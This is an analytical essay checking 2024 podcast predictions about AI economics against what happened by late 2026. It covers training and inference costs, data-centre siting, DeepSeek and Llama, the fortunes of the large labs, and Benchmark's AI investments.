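The four companies don't publish how their capex divides between training and inference. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) expects inference to eventually bring in more revenue than training, but adds that inference isn't cheap. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which roughly $5 billion went to research and training and $2 billion to inference. Most of the $5 billion paid for experiments and other development work rather than the final training runs of models OpenAI released.

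This weakens the picture of a single $30 billion bet. Final training runs can also be fairly cheap. Suppose a chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour to rent. Then 10^26 operations, more than most of the 2026 Claude models needed, would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $210 million. Modest Proposal was right to doubt that companies would soon spend $50 billion on one run, but companies spent far more than that on chips they could use for experiments, training and serving customers.

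Those fleets have grown quickly. Epoch AI found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. This is growth of about 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023. Epoch AI estimated in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) that capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. Newer chips account for much of that growth, which fits Modest Proposal's suggestion that test-time compute might lead to more specialized hardware.

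### One huge site or many small ones

Modest Proposal also expected data centres to change. In pretraining, many thousands of chips constantly exchange results while working on the same model, so they need very fast connections and usually sit close together. No customer is waiting, so a developer can choose a remote site with cheap power and keep the chips busy for months. In inference, a small group of chips can answer a question alone, and questions come in bursts from people who want a quick reply. He therefore concluded that nobody planning for inference would choose one site with a million chips. They would build smaller data centres around the country, with different needs for optical networks and the power grid.

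Bursts and delay are separate problems, though, and bursts are easier to handle in a large pool. If 25 sites each need 100 chips on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and each keeps two standard deviations in reserve, each needs 160 chips, or 4,000 in total. If the sites share their work and their demand is independent, total demand averages 2,500 chips with a standard deviation of 30 × √25, or 150, so the same reserve requires only 2,800 chips. Real demand isn't independent, because people in the same time zone work at the same hours, but an operator can fill quiet hours with training or other jobs that can wait. Puttagunta similarly concluded that bursts made the hyperscalers' big shared services more attractive.

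Network delay is a reason to put chips near users, but a weaker one for reasoning models. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a 4,000-kilometre trip across the United States and back takes about 40 milliseconds. That delay matters in a spoken conversation, but it adds only about 0.1% to the wait for an answer that takes 30 seconds to produce. The more computation a model does before answering, the less it matters where the chips are, which is nearly the opposite of what Modest Proposal expected from test-time compute.

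Companies have kept building huge sites. The largest operating in September 2026 was xAI's Colossus 2, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Meta is a partner in projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Mushonga told Rhodes that hyperscalers were moving to places such as Texas for available power or friendlier rules, and restarting closed nuclear plants that already had a grid connection. One very large site doesn't show where most inference runs, but electricity still seems to matter more than distance to users when companies choose sites.

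### How many questions go to reasoning models

One guest, apparently Puttagunta, doubted that reasoning would account for the vast majority of queries. He argued that people are impatient and may leave before a product finishes reasoning. He accepted that some jobs could run in the background for a day, but didn't think they were common or that customers were keen to buy them. He concluded that inference would need much less computing than training. The chief information officer of a large financial company had told him that the company had bought so many GPUs in advance that running AI applications on them was practically free.

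The guess held up well at first for ordinary chat. Sam Altman said in August 2025 that, with the release of GPT-5, the share of ChatGPT users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

The pattern is different for tokens, the units that computing costs depend on. OpenRouter passes requests to many different AI models. Its December 2025 study with the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz found that reasoning models' share of its tokens rose from almost none at the start of the year to more than half by the end. The figure doesn't describe everyone's use, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers. It also includes the text they send as well as the models' reasoning.

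Both results can be true. If 10% of queries go to a reasoning model and each uses 20 times as many tokens as an ordinary query, they account for 2/(2 + 0.9), or 69%, of all tokens. Puttagunta could therefore be right about impatient users but wrong about how much computing they would need.

He also underestimated how much work AI would do without a person waiting for the result. Rhodes pointed out in March 2026 that data centres now served agents as well as people, and that agents could keep working as long as they had chips and power, without the limits of human time and attention. S&P Global reported the same month that demand for AI capacity still exceeded supply. Developers had used up the spare capacity of 2024, as Puttagunta had warned they eventually would.

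### Nvidia and the companies downstream

Modest Proposal thought Nvidia would not be the worst hit if companies stopped building giant training sites. In the LongPort text, he says investors focused too much on Nvidia and too little on weaker businesses downstream of it, including those that build networks and supply power. He thought share prices did not yet reflect the risk. Nvidia can sell chips for inference as well as for training, but a supplier of equipment for enormous clusters may have fewer other sources of revenue.

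Investors gave a preview on 27 January 2025, when a cheap reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek made them doubt how many chips AI would need. Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, which took about $590 billion off its value, then the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. But several companies downstream fell further:

- Vertiv, which makes cooling and power equipment for data centres, fell by about 30%.
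- The power producers Vistra and Constellation fell by about 28% and 21%.
- Arista Networks, which makes network switches, fell by about 22%.
- GE Vernova, which makes turbines and grid equipment, fell by about 21%.

The order of the losses supports Modest Proposal, and their size suggests he was right that prices had left little room for bad news. The test is imperfect because investors feared that AI would need less computing overall, not that computing would move from training to inference, and because shares in smaller companies tend to swing more.

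The orders that investors feared losing kept coming. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) records that Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion in October 2025, the same month that Alphabet told investors it expected capacity to stay tight through 2026. By March 2026, Mushonga described order books at GE Vernova and Siemens Energy as evidence of a shortage. In late October 2026, shares in Alphabet, one of the buyers, fell by almost 13% in a day, the worst fall in its history according to Chittum. Alphabet had missed forecasts for revenue and earnings, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Slower growth in search also worried investors, so capex was only part of the reason for the fall.

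## Which companies would gain: small teams, the large labs or application makers

If giant training runs stopped improving models enough to justify their cost, the companies that could afford them would lose much of their advantage. The guests expected this to benefit small teams, cloud providers and, above all, companies that build products on AI models. Many of those companies did well, but so did the large labs, including Anthropic, which Modest Proposal thought had no workable strategy.

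### Reaching the frontier with five people

In the six weeks before the episode, Puttagunta had met teams of two to five people whose models competed with the best, at a tiny fraction of the usual cost. They started from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and trained it further for one purpose. Most of the credit went to Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, which came in seven sizes from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Later in the LongPort text, one of the guests narrows the claim, saying that a team could spend less than $1 million and match frontier models in specific uses but not broadly.

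The part of that narrower claim about cost is easy to believe. The GPU-hours below come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), except Llama's, which come from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). The last column assumes a flat $2 per GPU-hour, which is probably too low for the newer chips.

| Model | What its developer did | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Trained it from scratch | 30.8 million | $62 million |
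| Apertus-70B | Trained it from scratch | about 6 million | $12 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Trained it from scratch | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| MiniMax-M1 | Added reinforcement learning | 258,000 | $520,000 |
| Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B | Adapted Llama for Southeast Asia | 76,000 | $150,000 |
| Gemma-SEA-LION-9B | Adapted Google's Gemma for Southeast Asia | 1,350 | $2,700 |

A small start-up could pay for any of the last three, but only because somebody had already paid for the pretraining. MiniMax's figure also leaves out the cost of further pretraining on 7.5 trillion tokens before the reinforcement learning.

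Puttagunta's example was a small team that adapts Llama to write better code and sells the result inside its product. Cursor, which makes a code editor, did something similar in March 2026. Its Composer 2 model started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and came close to frontier models in Cursor's own coding tests. But Cursor had raised more than $3 billion by then, and it said that only about a quarter of the compute used to train the finished model came from Kimi, so it had paid for the rest itself.

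Benchmark had just backed its first model company, which Puttagunta described as two people with very little funding. He did not name it, and its identity is still unclear. Decart is a better-documented case of a small team building models. Three Israeli engineers founded it in 2023 to develop models that generate and edit video, and software that makes AI chips run more efficiently. Benchmark led a $32 million round that reportedly valued Decart at $500 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI world model startup Decart reels in $32M* (2024). 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市前的大并购* (2026) puts its valuation at close to $4 billion by May 2026. Anthropic then discussed buying Decart for $6 billion to improve its own inference but backed out, according to Globes' *Anthropic decides against $6b Decart acquisition* (2026). Decart shows that a small team could build a valuable model company, but it did so in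 video and chip software, and it raised $300 million in its latest round alone.

### What DeepSeek did and did not show

O'Shaughnessy brought up DeepSeek, which the hedge fund High-Flyer owns, as an example of a small team. DeepSeek released its two famous models just after the episode, V3 in late December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Many people took them as proof that anyone could now reach the frontier for a few million dollars.

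V3 was a poor example of what Puttagunta had described, because more than a hundred people worked on it and they trained it from scratch on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall, though it knew fewer facts in English and was slightly worse than Claude at software engineering. Both of those models had already been out for months.

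The famous $5.576 million cost of training V3 is 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed $2 each. The figure is plausible for the final run, though some people doubted it. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion, so Llama needs about 10.9 times as much computation per token. Meta trained Llama on a similar amount of text, and it took 11.1 times as many GPU-hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas and estimates a similar total for V3, about 2.5 million GPU-hours.

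It was a mistake to treat the cost of DeepSeek's final training run as the full cost of catching up. DeepSeek wrote that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Puttagunta thought that teams at the frontier were no longer very short of GPUs, but *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money.

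R1 is better evidence for the guests. DeepSeek trained V3's base model with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that an early version, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME mathematics competition. R1-Zero also mixed languages, was hard to read and did poorly at writing and general questions, so DeepSeek added more training stages to fix this. The finished R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and reasoning tests. DeepSeek later put the cost of getting from V3's base model to R1 at $294,000, which is well under the guests' $1 million but excludes the cost of the base model itself.

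DeepSeek also showed how cheaply a skill can spread by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It used R1's answers to train versions of Llama-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. Both beat OpenAI's o1-mini at mathematics and coding, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). These results support Puttagunta's warning that distillation makes models hard to defend against competitors, although someone still has to train the stronger model first. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models too. If so, some of DeepSeek's savings came from work that OpenAI had paid for.

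### Llama's fall and the open-weight models that replaced it

Puttagunta thought Llama was becoming a standard. If most developers built on its architecture, chipmakers and cloud providers would design their products to suit it, which would attract still more developers. Modest Proposal concluded that as long as Meta kept giving Llama away, labs selling models to businesses would struggle to earn much.

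Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. Maverick came second on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers and vote, but Meta had submitted a version tuned for conversation. The version that developers could download ranked far lower. Meta previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, but never released it. In July, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. The company's next major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 without its weights, although Meta said it hoped to release later versions openly.

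Chinese models took Llama's place. In late 2026 they are the best open-weight models, some months behind the strongest closed ones. Andreessen Horowitz writes in *Investing in Mirendil* that Chinese models currently fill the gap in open frontier models but are probably not the long-term solution. The firm was announcing an investment, so it had a reason to stress the gap. OpenAI also released open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025.

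So businesses still had good free models after Meta pulled back. The years since the episode are therefore a fair test of Modest Proposal's argument, even though he picked the wrong free model.

### Anthropic's missing strategy

Modest Proposal thought Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet might be the best model available, and he admired the company's researchers. But few consumers had heard of Claude, and he expected Llama to eliminate the profit in selling models to businesses, so he thought Anthropic lacked a strong position in either market. He also saw its latest investment, $4 billion from Amazon, as a sign that pretraining was not scaling well, because if it were, Anthropic would have needed far more money.

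Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the securities filing that Fortune described. Quarterly growth had slowed to about 47% and the company still lost money, but customers were clearly willing to pay for its products. It had also raised much more than $4 billion by then. 凤凰网 put its valuation at about $965 billion in August.

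The guests wrongly assumed that businesses would not pay much for a model somewhat better than a free one. Suppose a company gives a model a coding task, and each failure takes $100 worth of an engineer's time. An open-weight model costs $1 to run and fails 35% of the time, so the average task costs $36. A closed model costs $5 and fails 20% of the time, so the average task costs $25. The closed model saves the company $11 per task, even though it costs five times as much to run. Small differences in reliability are worth more on longer and more valuable tasks, and agents did little long work when the guests spoke.

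Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reached $1 billion in annualized revenue within about six months of its general release in May 2025. Anthropic didn't need a famous consumer brand to sell it. Programmers can tell fairly quickly whether a model's code works, so a better model could win customers without much advertising.

### OpenAI, Google and AWS

Modest Proposal found OpenAI the easiest lab to judge. His children knew what ChatGPT was but had never heard of Claude. He worried that Google and Meta could offer much the same thing for free, and Meta already reached more than 3 billion people. If OpenAI could survive that competition and its training costs fell, he thought it would soon be profitable.

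ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and Google's Gemini app had 650 million monthly users. The measures differ, but Google was close enough that Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI that December. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's users were paying, according to the Financial Times, and in early 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements on its free service. So the brand held up against free rivals, but OpenAI was also giving its product away to most users, and its training costs did not fall.

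Puttagunta pointed out that established companies like Google rarely fend off this kind of challenge. Modest Proposal thought Google had everything it needed to win, including DeepMind's experience with programs that learn by playing against themselves, but he was less sure that AI would be as good a business as internet search. Google now makes some of the strongest models, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, but with growth in search slowing, his doubt remains reasonable.

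Puttagunta expected AWS to become extremely powerful if pretraining flattened. Developers had found the labs' own services unreliable, and he thought they would come to care more about reliability than about having the newest model. AWS had the largest cloud and was willing to host almost everyone's models. This approach worked, and by the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was growing by about 39% a year, though Google's cloud grew faster. But AWS also relied heavily on Anthropic and OpenAI, two frontier labs that the guests had expected to lose power. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024 and built huge data centres for it, and OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with AWS in November 2025.

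### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

Puttagunta wanted models to change more slowly because a developer might spend months building tools to make up for a weakness that the next model didn't have. He said companies had put off such work for a year and a half. If labs now improved reasoning instead, a developer that made its product faster or gave the model better data would keep that advantage.

He added that inference had become 100 to 200 times cheaper in two years. His first AI companies had paid about $15 to $20 per million tokens in 2022. By late 2024, they sent most requests to small models, kept expensive models for a few hard requests, and in some cases had gross margins of 95%.

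OpenAI's prices partly support him: a given level of ability became much cheaper, but the best model did not. In late 2022, its best text model cost $20 per million tokens. In July 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a better model, at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. That was 133 times cheaper for input and 33 times cheaper for output. But o1, its best reasoning model at the end of 2024, cost $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens.

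Application makers then started using far more tokens. A 2,000-token answer at $20 per million costs 4 cents. An agent that uses 2 million tokens at $1 per million costs $2, or 50 times as much, even though each token costs a twentieth as much. In mid-2025, Cursor changed its pricing because newer models used more tokens per request. Customers got unexpected bills, and the company apologized and offered refunds.

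### How Benchmark's companies fared

Benchmark had a large financial stake in this part of the argument, because most of its 25 AI investments were in application companies. *VC Firms Contest Whether Venture's Future Is To Go Big* (Griffith, 2024) puts the total at about 20 and the fund at $425 million rather than $500 million. Puttagunta said the firm had invested this quickly only twice before, in the mid-1990s and after Apple opened its App Store. In quieter periods it made five to seven investments a year.

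Leya, now called Legora, is the clearest success among the application companies Puttagunta named. Its software helps lawyers research and review documents. Puttagunta said such tools raised law firms' profits because they replaced junior work that the firms often could not bill for. Legora has passed $200 million in annual recurring revenue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Swedish legal AI firm Legora raises $550M led by Atreides*). It took less than 18 months to get from $1 million to $100 million, and under six more to double that. *Legora Raised a $550 Million Series E at an $8.8 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that the October 2026 round valued the company at $8.8 billion, up from $5.6 billion six months earlier. That is about 44 times its recurring revenue, so investors are counting on much more growth. Its rival Harvey is valued at $15.5 billion.

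Legora grew while the underlying models kept changing, so it did not need the stability that Puttagunta hoped for. The labs also began to compete with application makers. When Anthropic released a legal plug-in for Claude in February 2026, shares in the legal publisher Thomson Reuters fell by about 16% in a day. The fall supports his view that established software companies were vulnerable, but the threat came from a lab as well as from start-ups.

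11x, which sells an AI salesperson, did badly. Griffith reports that Benchmark led a $24 million investment in it in 2024, and that Andreessen Horowitz soon led another of $50 million that nearly quadrupled its valuation. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that 11x had displayed the names of companies that were not its customers and that many real customers had left. Its chief executive stepped down two months later. The quick sales that excited Puttagunta, in which a contract follows a 30-day trial, can also bring in customers who soon leave.

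The other companies he mentioned mostly did well:

- Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, reached a valuation of $10 billion in September 2025.
- Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for developers, reached $4 billion that October.
- LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, reached $1.25 billion the same month.

These are prices investors paid for private shares, and Benchmark can't spend the gains until it sells. The big liquid return came from a hardware company, the chipmaker Cerebras, which Benchmark first backed in 2016, long before ChatGPT. Puttagunta had mentioned its very fast inference in the episode. When Cerebras went public in 2026, Benchmark's stake was worth $3.25 billion at the offer price, according to The Next Web's *Benchmark breaks its own rule with a $2bn raise*. That is 6.5 times the size of the $500 million fund.

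Paper gains on application companies can be uncertain. Benchmark later led a $75 million round in Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent and reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue within eight months. Meta agreed to buy Manus for about $2 billion, but Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026.

In June 2026, Benchmark raised $2 billion, including $1.25 billion for its first fund for later-stage companies. According to The Next Web, the firm's small funds had probably kept it out of OpenAI and Anthropic. As Puttagunta had said, the biggest labs were too expensive for such funds, but by not investing, Benchmark missed Anthropic's rise to a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.
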